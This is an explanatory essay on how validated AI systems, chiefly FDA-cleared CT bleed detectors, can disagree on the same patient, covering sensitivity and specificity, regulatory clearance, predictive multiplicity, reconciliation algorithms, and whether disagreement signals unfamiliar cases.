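# What to do when independently validated AI systems disagree on a high-stakes judgment

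## What does validating an AI system show?

Hospitals, forensic laboratories and AI companies use AI systems to make judgments that people act on, such as whether a scan shows bleeding, whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample, or whether another model's output is acceptable. Before such a system goes into use, somebody normally validates it by testing it on cases with known answers, to estimate how often it is right on cases of that kind. Two systems can both pass validation and still give opposite verdicts on the same case. We call such a case a split.

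The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared programs from two competing companies, Aidoc and Viz.ai, that look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans of the head. In a comparison at one academic medical centre over six weeks of 2023, the two programs disagreed on 87 of 1,192 scans, according to a summary that Aidoc hosts on its website. Radiologists reviewed those 87 scans and found a real bleed in 43 of them. Aidoc has an interest in the result because its program caught 99.2% of the bleeds and Viz.ai's caught 68.7%, though Viz.ai's raised fewer false alarms.

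### From a test set to a pass mark

When the FDA cleared Scaida BrainCT-ICH, a bleed detector from the Canadian company mlHealth 360, it published a summary that describes the whole validation in about a page (FDA, 2025). The company used a test set, a collection of cases with known answers that is separate from the data used to build the system. The set contained 294 head scans from three American institutions, two of which contributed no development data. Three neuroradiologists supplied the known answers, and the most experienced of them broke ties. These answers are therefore careful expert readings, and any mistakes in them introduce errors into the measured accuracy.

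A detector of this kind gives each scan a score that rises with the estimated likelihood of bleeding, and reports a positive finding when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms. The Aidoc and Viz.ai results differ roughly as they would if the systems used different thresholds, but the published percentages are not enough to tell whether the difference comes from the thresholds or from how well each system distinguishes scans with bleeding from scans without it.

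With the threshold in place, every scan in the test set falls into one of four boxes. For Scaida, the percentages in the FDA's summary work out to these counts:

| | Bleed present (188 scans) | No bleed (106 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Program reports a bleed | 163 caught | 12 false alarms |
| Program reports no bleed | 25 missed | 94 correctly cleared |

Sensitivity is the share of scans with a bleed that the program flags, here 163 of 188, or 86.7%. Specificity is the share of scans without a bleed that it clears, here 94 of 106, or 88.7%. The company also reported an area under the curve of 0.926, which is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with a bleed scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without one. That number summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, so it is a poor guide to how often the program errs at the threshold a hospital uses.

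mlHealth 360 had fixed its pass mark beforehand. For both sensitivity and specificity, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to exceed 80%. (A confidence interval is the range of true averages that a sample of this size leaves plausible.) The intervals ran from 81.1% to 90.8% for sensitivity and from 81.2% to 93.4% for specificity, so Scaida passed, with little to spare and with 25 missed bleeds. There is nothing improper in that. Anyone who sets a pass mark at 80% has decided to accept a certain number of errors, without knowing which future patients they will fall on.

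### Why an average is no guarantee for one patient

The 86.7% is the rate across all 188 patients, and an individual patient's chances depend on what their bleed looks like. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) tested four products on 436 emergency scans from a hospital in Seoul, 52 of which showed bleeding. Overall sensitivity was between 85% and 92%. All four products caught every large-volume bleed, but each missed between 17% and 35% of the small ones. The products were therefore more likely to catch a large bleed than the overall rate suggests and less likely to catch a small one, although 52 bleeds are too few to estimate either rate precisely.

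Detection rates also vary by type of bleed. In the pooled results of the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, commercial systems caught 94.8% of bleeds within the brain tissue but 83.5% of subdural bleeds, which lie under the brain's outer membrane.

The chance that a positive verdict is correct also depends on how common the condition is where the system is used. Bleeds made up 64% of Scaida's test set, and 163 of its 175 alarms there were correct, or 93%. Bleeds are far less common in emergency departments. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) reported bleeding in 4.5% of patients at a Stockholm hospital. If Scaida had the same sensitivity and specificity there as in its test set, then among 1,000 patients it would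 flag 39 of the 45 with a bleed and 108 of the 955 without one. Only 39 of those 147 alarms would be correct, or about 27%, compared with 93% in the test set.

### The validated range

Measured accuracy applies only to the validated range, meaning the kinds of cases that the validation data represented well enough. Scaida's test set contained nobody under 22, so a child's scan is clearly outside its validated range, and the FDA's clearance excludes such patients too. Other limits take some arithmetic to find. Siemens scanners produced 9.9% of the test images, which is about 29 scans, and epidural bleeds (between the skull and the brain's outer membrane) made up about 14 of the 188 positives. The Seoul and Stockholm hospitals both scanned their patients on Siemens machines, and a similar hospital that bought Scaida would mostly be hoping that results from other makers' scanners carry over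 to its own.

Researchers also narrow the range when they decide which cases to leave out. The Seoul study began with 615 scans and dropped 179. Of these, 63 were merely follow-up scans. The other 116 went because of something about the image or the patient:

- 71 had heavy distortion from metal
- 21 had heavy distortion from movement
- 15 came from patients who had lost part of the skull to surgery
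- 7 showed bleeding of mixed age
- 2 showed bleeding from a tumour

These exclusions make sense for a fair comparison between products. But an emergency department still has to treat all 116 patients, and the study's accuracy figures do not cover them.

The same thing can happen in any field. A DNA analysis program that did well on fresh samples from two people may be used on a degraded trace with four contributors, and a diagnostic system that did well on common diseases may be used on a patient with a rare one.

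Accuracy outside the validated range is unknown, not necessarily low. The training data for VeriScout, another bleed detector, contained no postoperative scans and none with severe distortion. *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* nevertheless found that such scans did not reduce its performance. That result gives some reason to include such scans in the validated range, at least for VeriScout.

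Even for ordinary scans, a product's measured sensitivity varies from place to place. Viz.ai's detector, at 68.7% in the comparison with Aidoc, reached 85% on 4,203 scans from a South Florida hospital in *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*. Aidoc's sensitivity fell from 99.2% to 90.3% in Stockholm. Differences in method probably explain some of this variation. The Florida study treated the radiologist's reading as the truth, so a bleed that both the radiologist and the program missed would have counted as a correct negative. Across 32 studies of 13 products, *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found sensitivities from 68.2% to 99.7%, and it identified four more products with no published studies. A single sensitivity figure in a brochure is therefore weak evidence of how well the product will perform in a particular hospital.

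### Two meanings of "independent"

People call two AI systems independent in two senses. Organisational independence means that different organisations built and tested them. Statistical independence means that their errors are unrelated, so knowing that one system missed a bleed does not help predict whether the other missed it too. Organisational independence does not imply statistical independence, and a buyer who assumes it does will put too much faith in a second opinion.

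Suppose two programs each have Scaida's sensitivity, so each misses 13.3% of bleeds. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same bleed 1.8% of the time (0.133 × 0.133), and they will disagree on 23% of all bleeds (2 × 0.867 × 0.133). If their errors are identical, they will never disagree, and both will miss the same 13.3% of bleeds. Two separate validation reports are compatible with either possibility, because each report gives only one system's totals. Finding out which is true requires running both programs on the same cases and comparing their errors.

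The 23% also means that frequent disagreement needs no special explanation. Two systems that are each wrong about one time in eight, on different patients, will often disagree even when both are as accurate as they were in validation.

The Seoul results are a reason to doubt that errors are unrelated in practice. The four products came from four different companies, yet all of them missed small bleeds and none missed large ones. Programs can make related errors just because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that half of all bleeds are small, and that each of two programs misses 26.6% of the small ones and none of the large ones. Each still misses 13.3% overall. Even if chance alone decides which small bleeds each program misses, they will both miss 3.5% of all bleeds, twice the rate for unrelated errors. The rate will be higher again if some small bleeds are harder than others for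 every program.

"Independently validated" can also mean that someone other than the developer ran the test. Scaida was organisationally independent of its competitors, but mlHealth 360 ran the validation itself.

### What clearance and CE marking certify

In the United States, bleed detectors of this type reach the market through 510(k) clearance, a procedure for devices of low to moderate risk. According to FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the agency decides whether a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. High-risk devices face a stricter procedure, premarket approval, which requires an independent demonstration that the device is safe and effective. For Scaida, the existing device was another company's detector, InferRead CT Stroke.AI, and mlHealth 360 ran no clinical tests.

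The federal regulation for this class of software, in the text that FindLaw reproduces, requires the comparison to use a test set with enough cases from important subgroups, including different imaging equipment, to estimate performance in each. The manufacturer must publish confidence intervals and state on the label the situations in which the device may fail. The FDA also appears to enforce its standards. In April 2026 it refused a petition to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from review. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency said it had put every submission under one product code on hold before eventually clearing it, in each case partly because of shortcomings in the performance testing or its results.

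The regulation also limits the software to triage, which means flagging urgent scans so that a radiologist reads them sooner. The software removes no scans from the queue, and the normal standard of care remains the default for every patient. According to the FDA's summary for Scaida, the program is not a diagnostic device. So when one cleared program flags a scan and the other does not, the missing flag is weaker than a finding of "no bleed". A doctor who treats it as that finding is using the program for a purpose the FDA never cleared.

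In Europe the equivalent is the CE mark. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Conformity assessment* explains that the manufacturer assesses whether its device meets the legal requirements, either alone or with an outside assessor called a notified body, depending on the device's risk class. The manufacturer then signs a declaration that the device complies. The Danish Medicines Agency's *CE marking* describes the mark as a symbol that the product meets the legal requirements. When the law requires a notified body, the manufacturer chooses it and pays its fee, according to G_NIUS's *CE marking*, a French government guide.

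A product can get FDA clearance or a CE mark without being tested against all its competitors on the same patients, or in the hospital that is about to buy it. Järlevi and colleagues tested three detectors that had both, found that they caught between 61% and 90% of the same bleeds, and recommend that hospitals validate locally before use. Most imaging models have been trained only on retrospective data, as the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pointed out in the debate over the petition, and prospective trials remain scarce. The American regulation also contains no instructions for a hospital whose two cleared devices give different answers.

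In its refusal letter, the FDA observed that, for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the software's output matches the true state of disease until after it has led to a misdiagnosis. In the emergency department, a bleed may call for reversing the patient's blood thinners and summoning a neurosurgeon. If there is no bleed, stopping blood thinners can do an older patient serious harm. Both programs perform respectably on average, but only one has flagged a bleed, and the doctor must act before knowing which is right. Should the doctor follow one of the programs, apply a rule fixed in advance, treat the case as having no verdict, or hand it to someone with the authority to settle it? And should anyone tell the patient that the programs disagree?

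## Why do equally accurate models answer differently?

A single company can train the same model twice on the same scans and get two programs that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular patients. Disagreement between programs from rival companies, such as Aidoc and Viz.ai, is less surprising.

Equally accurate models can answer differently because training involves chance. A neural network turns a scan into a score using many adjustable values called weights. Developers usually start at least some of the weights at random, show the network labelled examples in small batches, and adjust the weights after each batch to reduce the error. The final weights depend partly on the starting ones. A number called the random seed fixes these random choices, so a developer can repeat a run exactly or change the seed to get a different model. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon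 Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates three sources of this randomness by training pools of 100 models: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. None of these sources carries information about bleeding or anything else a model has to learn.

### Many good models for one dataset

Statisticians knew of this problem well before modern neural networks. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. If a statistician wants the best equation using five of 30 variables, there are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of them fit the data to within 1% of the best. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration, and only one variable appeared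 in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random starting weights each time. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions, all with about the same error on the test set.

The formal version of the idea is the Rashomon set. Take a family of models F, a dataset, a measure of error, and a baseline model f₀, usually the best one that anybody has found in the family. For a chosen tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model in the family whose error is at most ε above the baseline's:

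R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε }

If the baseline errs on 8% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model in the family that errs on 9% or fewer belongs to the set. Nobody can list all the members for a large neural network, so researchers sample them, usually by training the same network repeatedly with different random seeds.

Breiman mostly worried about explanation, because equally good equations differed on which variables mattered. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied how such models behave in use. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but which the developer sets aside for testing. The models may have learnt quite different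 things, but these differences don't show up in the held-out test and appear only later, when conditions change.

Failures of this kind already had a common explanation, which is that models learn shortcuts. One skin cancer model, for example, relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. But D'Amour and colleagues found that identically trained models often fail in different ways, which wouldn't happen if the training data forced every good model to take the same shortcut.

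One of their experiments used a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. The team trained ten copies on photographs from the United States and India, varying only the random starting weights for the last stage of training. They tested the copies on a standard set of 3,712 images and on 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Performance varied more between copies on the new camera. A small test set produces more variation by chance, but the difference in spread was larger than chance alone would usually produce (2.47 standard errors, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave risk estimates that matched the true rates of disease almost equally well on each of the four familiar cameras, but they differed considerably in how well their estimates matched on the new one.

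This is decent evidence, though it comes from ten models and one unfamiliar camera. A similar experiment on photographs of skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between copies by more than chance would explain for only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03), and the team described that result as exploratory.

Models with nearly equal accuracy can still disagree a good deal, even on ordinary inputs. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, averaged 75.9% accuracy on the usual test of everyday objects, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. Yet two copies gave different answers for 16% of those pictures on average. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points.

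### Two ways to count the conflicts

When models from the same Rashomon set make conflicting predictions for the same person, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun proposed two measures of it in 2020. Both compare a baseline model, such as the one a hospital already uses, with the rest of its Rashomon set.

- Ambiguity is the share of people whose verdict at least one other model in the set would reverse.
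- Discrepancy is the largest share of verdicts that would change if the hospital replaced its model with a single other model from the set.

In symbols, let [f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)] equal 1 if model f and the baseline give person i different verdicts, and 0 if they agree. For n people:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over f in R(ε) of [f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over f in R(ε) of (1/n) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

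Ambiguity is the share of people whose verdict changes under at least one alternative model, while discrepancy is the largest share whose verdicts change under any single alternative. Suppose three alternative models each reverse the verdicts of a different five patients out of 100. Ambiguity is then 15% and discrepancy is 5%. A hospital planning a software update would care more about discrepancy, while a patient wondering whether another equally good model would have given a different answer would care about ambiguity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to risk scores by counting a conflict whenever the estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount.

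Both measures describe a worst case, and ambiguity can only stay the same or rise as researchers add models to the set. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending, found that how far good models' predictions overlap matters more than how many distinct good models there are. Multiplicity may be much milder than in the worst case. Somebody with two systems mainly needs to know how often two typical models disagree.

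### Fifteen hundred medical models

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured this in medical imaging. They trained 50 models for each pairing of five datasets (abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays and retinal scans) with four network architectures, for a total of 1,000 models. Within each pairing, the models differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer. The researchers trained another 500 models to study the effect of model size.

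Only two of the 1,000 models were statistically distinguishable from the most accurate model in their pairing, but the tests could miss large differences. In one pairing, the best model erred on 7.1% of the 156 breast ultrasound test images, and another model would have had to err on 17.9% for the difference to be statistically significant. A test that compares two models image by image found many more differences. For one architecture on the abdominal CT scans, only 6 of the other 49 models remained indistinguishable from the best one. Some models in these sets are therefore probably worse than others. But a developer looking at overall accuracy would have had little basis for choosing between them, because the models that did best on the validation images often did poorly on the test images, and vice versa.

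Lockfisch and colleagues call a prediction unstable if even one of the 50 models disagrees with the rest. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. To measure how unstable each image was, they calculated the chance that two models drawn at random would give it the same label. If M models vote, and n₁ choose the first label, n₂ the second and so on, then:

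agreement = [ n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + … ] / [ M(M − 1) ]

The top line counts the pairs of models that agree, and the bottom line counts all pairs. Suppose 40 of 50 models call a lump malignant and 10 call it benign. Agreement is (40 × 39 + 10 × 9) / (50 × 49), which is 1,650 / 2,450, or about 0.67. Although four in five models give the same answer, a hospital that picked two of the 50 models at random would have about a one in three chance of getting different answers for this patient.

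With only two labels, some models must agree, so the figure can't fall below 0.49, its value for a 25 to 25 vote. The team therefore rescaled the measure so that the most even vote possible scores 0 and a unanimous vote scores 1. On that scale, the 40 to 10 vote scores (0.67 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.36. A 49 to 1 vote scores 0.92, but the image still counts as unstable.

The 50% figure for breast ultrasounds is thus another worst case. Two random models from that same group disagreed on only 10.6% of the images. The same architecture, EfficientNetB2, gave these results on four of the datasets:

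| Images | Average error | Chance that two models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Abdominal CT | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Retinal scans | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| Breast ultrasound | 11.5% | 10.6% |

The retinal and ultrasound models in the last two rows were wrong about equally often, but the retinal models disagreed less than half as much. These rates imply that when one retinal model was wrong, a second was also wrong at least 80% of the time. The ultrasound models shared errors too, since they would have disagreed on about 20% of the images if their errors had been unrelated. Comparing models cannot expose a mistake that all of them make, and Lockfisch and colleagues found such mistakes in the chest X-rays even when they combined ten models.

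### Why more accurate models disagreed less

In 2022 Black, Raghavan and Barocas argued that developers who gain accuracy by making a model more complex should also expect more predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models give different answers for the same case. A more complex model can draw a more intricate boundary between positive and negative cases, so it can fit the same data in more ways.

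Lockfisch and colleagues tested this by comparing a network with 5.3 million weights to a related one with 19.5 million. With the larger network, average accuracy on the retinal scans rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On the breast ultrasounds, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1% and unanimity by 12.8 points. On the other three datasets, the larger network was at most slightly more accurate, and unanimity changed by less than one point.

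This is probably because two models can disagree about a case only if at least one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on 5% of cases, they can disagree on at most 10%, and halving their error rates halves that limit. The earlier argument could still hold when added complexity doesn't improve accuracy, but these networks were already very large, and making them larger without making them more accurate had little effect on how often they disagreed.

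However, a more accurate model can reduce disagreement overall and still create disputes about patients whose cases were previously unanimous. When the team switched to the larger network, 31% of the breast ultrasounds moved between unanimous and disputed, some in each direction.

### Rival vendors differ in more than a seed

Products from different companies have much less in common than the nearly identical models in these experiments. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists several choices that can lead developers to different but equally good models, including how they formulate the problem, which features they use, what data they train on and what type of model they pick. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) adds preprocessing, where developers have to handle noise, missing values and measurement errors. *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a survey by Ganesh, Taïk and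 Farnadi (2025), also treats developers' design choices as a source of arbitrariness in a model's predictions.

Two companies that do everything else identically can still produce different models if their training data differ. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that data collection is itself random, so the same procedure would have produced a different model if a different set of patients had been seen that year. Two programs that give a patient the same score can also answer differently if they use different thresholds.

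A seed experiment therefore captures one source of disagreement among many, and its results probably understate how often two vendors' products would disagree.

Separately trained models do come to agree under some conditions, as *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves for several common training methods. One of them is stacking, in which a developer trains k models and then fits an equation that combines their outputs. Let R(k) be the average squared error after stacking k models. If two developers do this independently, the expected squared difference between their predictions is at most 4 × (R(k) − R(2k)). For example, if going from 100 models to 200 would lower the squared error by only 0.001, the expected squared difference is at most 0.004, which corresponds to a typical gap of about six percentage points. Developers who would gain little from doubling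 the size of their system should therefore find that their predictions are close.

The theorem requires both developers to draw their data from the same population, which may not be true of companies that get their scans from different hospitals. It does not require the predictions to be good, so two stacked systems can agree closely even when both predict poorly.

### What disagreement over many people reveals

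*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) argues that there can be grounds for preferring one prediction to another even when the models are equally accurate. If two models disagree widely about a large group of people, the outcomes in that group will show that at least one model is wrong and how to correct it.

Their algorithm, Reconcile, works on models that predict probabilities. The user first decides how large a gap between two predictions counts as a disagreement (call it ε) and what share of the population may remain in disagreement (call it α). Suppose the models predict whether a patient will return to hospital within a month, and the user chooses a gap of 20 percentage points and a share of 5%. The procedure is then:

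1. Find all the patients for whom the two predictions differ by more than 20 points. If they make up less than 5% of the population, stop.
2. Divide them into two regions, one where model A gives the higher probability and one where model B does.
3. In each region, compare each model's average prediction with the share of patients who actually returned.
4. Find the largest error, giving more weight to larger regions, and shift that model's predictions throughout the region by the amount of the error.
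5. Start again with the corrected model.

For example, a region might contain 10% of all patients. Model A gives them an average risk of 30% and model B gives them 60%. In the records, 55% of these patients returned. Model A's average was 25 points too low and model B's was 5 points too high, so the algorithm adds 25 points to each of A's predictions in the region.

Correcting A lowers its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 if the patient returned, 0 if not). The score falls by the size of the region times the square of the error, here 0.10 × 0.25², or 0.00625. Correcting B would have lowered B's score by only 0.00025, so the algorithm starts with A. The two averages are now 55% and 60%. Some individual predictions may still be more than 20 points apart, and the next round deals with those if there are enough.

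Averaging the two models' estimates requires no outcome data. It gives 45%, which is closer to the truth than A's estimate but further from it than B's. We need the outcomes to see that B was nearly right.

The process has to end because each correction lowers one model's Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and a Brier score cannot fall below zero. While the models disagree about at least a share α of the population, one of the two regions contains at least α/2 of it. The models' averages in that region differ by more than ε, so at least one average is off by ε/2 or more. Correcting that error lowers the model's Brier score by at least αε²/8, or at least αε²/16 after the algorithm rounds the correction.

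This is consistent with the experiments with seeds, because those compare models within one fixed family, and a corrected model usually falls outside it. The family can contain many equally good models, but if two of them disagree widely, at least one can be improved. Roth and colleagues conclude that a developer who keeps two such models unchanged is ignoring evidence that could improve at least one of them.

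*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) later tested Reconcile on five real datasets, including records about income, crime and credit. All five were tables, but the algorithm uses only the models' predictions, so the type of input data, such as images, should not matter.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, reconciled 25 models at once on each of four datasets. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks, so they varied more than copies of one model trained with different random seeds. The method repeatedly takes the pairs that disagree most, finds which model in each pair did worse on the disputed validation cases, and moves its predictions partly towards the true outcomes and partly towards the average of all 25 models. It keeps a correction only if it reduces the error on those cases. The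 method cut the rate of disagreement by between 90.5% and 99.8%, counting any gap above five percentage points as a disagreement.

Some of that reduction in disagreement is built in, because the method pulls the models towards their average. Accuracy is a better test, and the results there were mixed. Compared with averaging the 25 models, the method raised accuracy by 2.6% on one dataset but lowered it by 0.7% on COMPAS, which records whether defendants reoffended. Disagreement also fell the most on COMPAS. The method does little about biases that all the models share, since it looks for errors only where they disagree.

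For that reason, Haghighat and colleagues add two further steps. Local patching checks each model against the outcomes of similar people, whether or not the models disagree. Outlier correction changes the labels of cases that the good models consistently get wrong, which seems risky in medicine because a correct diagnosis of a rare disease could look exactly like a labelling error.

### Why this does not settle the next case

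All these methods need many known outcomes. Roth and colleagues require fresh data that neither developer used for training. If the region in the example contains 1,000 patients with known outcomes, the 55% is accurate to within about three percentage points, enough to show that both models were off. With only 100 patients, the margin is about ten points, which still rules out A's 30% but not B's 60%. Halving the share of people on whom the models may still disagree requires roughly eight times as much data.

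The methods also need access to both models. A hospital with two commercial bleed detectors may see only whether each one raised a flag, and it cannot rewrite either company's software. It could apply corrections to the underlying scores if the vendors supplied them. With only the flags, it can still count how many past disputed scans showed a real bleed. For Aidoc and Viz.ai, 49% did. That figure is useful, though it is only an average over past disputes, and separate figures for each program's flags would be more useful.

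It is also not always obvious which group to take the rate from. A patient with a disputed scan may be over 80 and on blood thinners, and the rate of bleeding may differ between all patients with disputed scans, those over 80, and those on blood thinners. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrower group is more like the patient but has fewer cases to count, and a group that matched the patient in every respect would usually contain only that patient.

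Reconciled models can still give opposite verdicts. In the worked example, the averages ended up at 55% and 60%. If the hospital acts on any risk above 58%, the models still split on a patient with those two predictions, even though they nearly agree on the risk.

Roth and colleagues acknowledge this. They imagine a man named Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree, and write, "We can say nothing about Kasey's true individual probability." They can promise only that few people are in Kasey's position, so an institution can give such cases more attention, for instance from a panel of experts. Even that promise holds only for the population from which the outcome data came. A clinic that bought a new type of retinal camera last week has no outcomes yet for patients photographed with it, so it can't yet use Reconcile for them.

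## Does disagreement show that a case lies outside what validation covered?

The clinic with the new retinal camera has no outcomes to learn from yet, but it can see at once when two systems disagree about a patient. Sometimes they disagree because the case lies outside the validated range, where nobody has measured either system's accuracy. But good systems also disagree on ordinary cases, and they can agree on cases unlike anything in their validation data. How strongly a disagreement suggests that a case is outside the validated range depends on how often the systems disagree inside that range and how often they disagree outside it.

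### How often good systems split on ordinary cases

Suppose two systems each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, their errors are unrelated, and 5% of patients have the disease. For 10,000 patients, all within the validated range, we would expect these results:

| | Disease (500 patients) | No disease (9,500 patients) | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 405 | 95 | 81% |
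| Split | 90 | 1,710 | 5% |
| Both negative | 5 | 7,695 | under 0.1% |

The systems disagree on 1,800 patients, or 18%, even though both are performing as well as they did in validation. A patient on whom they disagree has the same 5% chance of disease as before testing.

This follows from the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable a result is in a patient with the disease than in one without it. For each of these systems, the ratio is 90% to 10%, or 9, for a positive result and 10% to 90%, or 1/9, for a negative one. When the systems split, the two ratios cancel out, because 9 × 1/9 = 1. Two positives give 9 × 9 = 81, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into odds of 81 to 19, or a chance of 81%.

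They cancel exactly only because the systems are equally accurate and each system's sensitivity equals its specificity. If one system is more accurate, its verdict is more likely to be correct. Either way, the disagreement is not evidence that a patient falls outside the validated range, since every patient in the table was inside it.

Real systems usually share some errors, so they disagree less often than this, and validating them on the same cases shows how often. Aidoc and Viz.ai disagreed on 7.3% of scans in the comparison described earlier, which covered about 200 scans a week. A hospital with that baseline should expect 14 or 15 disagreements in a typical week, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 22. Several weeks with 25 or more would suggest that something had changed, such as the patients, the scanner or one of the programs. The count wouldn't show which scans were responsible.

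### What one split adds

We can do a similar calculation for the validated range itself. Suppose 2% of cases lie outside it, and the systems split on 30% of those and 5% of the rest. These figures are purely illustrative. Among 10,000 cases:

| | Out of range (200 cases) | In range (9,800 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems split | 60 | 490 |
| Systems agree | 140 | 9,310 |

Of the 550 splits, 60 are on out-of-range cases, so a split raises the chance that a case is out of range from 2% to about 11%. Eight out of nine splits are still on ordinary cases. The systems also agree on 140 of the 200 out-of-range cases, so 70% of these cases produce no warning.

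Even if the systems were sensitive enough to disagree on every out-of-range case, only 200 of the 690 disagreements (29%) would involve such cases, because there are so many ordinary cases.

The share of all cases that are out of range makes a bigger difference. Suppose the clinic's new camera puts 20% of its cases out of range, and the split rate within each group stays the same. Among 10,000 cases, there would be 600 out-of-range splits and 400 ordinary ones, so a split would mean a 60% chance that the case was out of range. The overall split rate would rise from 5.5% to 10%. In a week of 200 cases, that is about 20 splits instead of 11, which would stand out from chance in most weeks. The clinic might therefore learn that its cases have changed well before it can tell which ones are out of range.

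All of this assumes that systems disagree more often on unfamiliar cases. If they disagreed on 5% of cases both inside and outside the range that validation covered, a disagreement would be no evidence of whether a case was inside it.

### Do models disagree more on unfamiliar data?

The usual reason to expect more disagreement on unfamiliar cases is that training forces models to behave alike only where there are training examples. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) used this idea to measure uncertainty. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several copies of a network, five by default, trained with different random seeds. The team trained networks to read handwritten digits and then showed them letters. As they added networks, the ensemble became less certain about the letters but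 stayed confident about digits.

However, the networks agreed most about the letter I. It was as foreign to the training data as any other letter, but it had the features that all the networks had learnt to associate with a 1.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, questioned whether the disagreement itself was useful. An ensemble's uncertainty about a case has two parts:

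uncertainty of the average prediction = disagreement between models + average uncertainty of each model

Here uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squares of the models' average probabilities for each outcome, and disagreement is the variance of the models' probabilities, summed over the outcomes. If two models both put the chance of a bleed at 50%, the uncertainty is 0.5 and none of it comes from disagreement. If one puts it at 99% and the other at 1%, the average is still 50% and the uncertainty is the same, but 0.48 of it comes from disagreement.

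Abe and colleagues tested 13 ensembles on ordinary pictures and on pictures from other sources. The models in an ensemble disagreed more on the unfamiliar pictures. But when the team compared pictures about which the individual models were equally uncertain, the difference shrank to a few percentage points or was not statistically significant. One model's uncertainty would have indicated unfamiliar pictures about as well as disagreement did. Ensembles that combined different designs were also no more accurate on unfamiliar pictures than their accuracy on ordinary ones would predict.

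This is a good argument against buying a second system just to detect unfamiliar cases, if the first one reports how certain it is. It applies less to a hospital whose detector returns only a flag, because a second program's verdict may be its only other sign of uncertainty. And rival products differ in more than their random starting weights, which *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) identifies as the source of disagreement in a deep ensemble.

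Deep ensembles are still the standard method. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), they consistently beat the main alternatives at detecting unfamiliar data. The review also reports that their apparent advantage narrows once developers calibrate the individual networks, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

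Some ensembles hardly disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied ensembles of networks that make predictions about linked data. The networks in an ensemble started with different weights but ended up making nearly identical predictions, even on shifted data where their errors grew. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that an ensemble never compares a new case with the training cases. If its members have all learnt the same wrong thing, they will look certain.

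Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A model trained only to distinguish cats from dogs can be unsure which of the two a picture shows, but it cannot indicate that the picture shows neither. It may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other, and it may be unsure about a blurry photograph of a cat. Adding more models doesn't help, because they all have the same two labels. Two bleed detectors could likewise agree that a scan shows no bleed when it shows a disease that neither was trained on.

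I find this a convincing argument against treating disagreement as a test of unfamiliarity, but disagreement is still informative. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unusual situations in reinforcement learning, sensibly treats disagreement as a useful proxy for models' uncertainty, since models often disagree more where training data are sparse, but not as a complete measure of how unusual a case is.

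### Estimating errors without known answers

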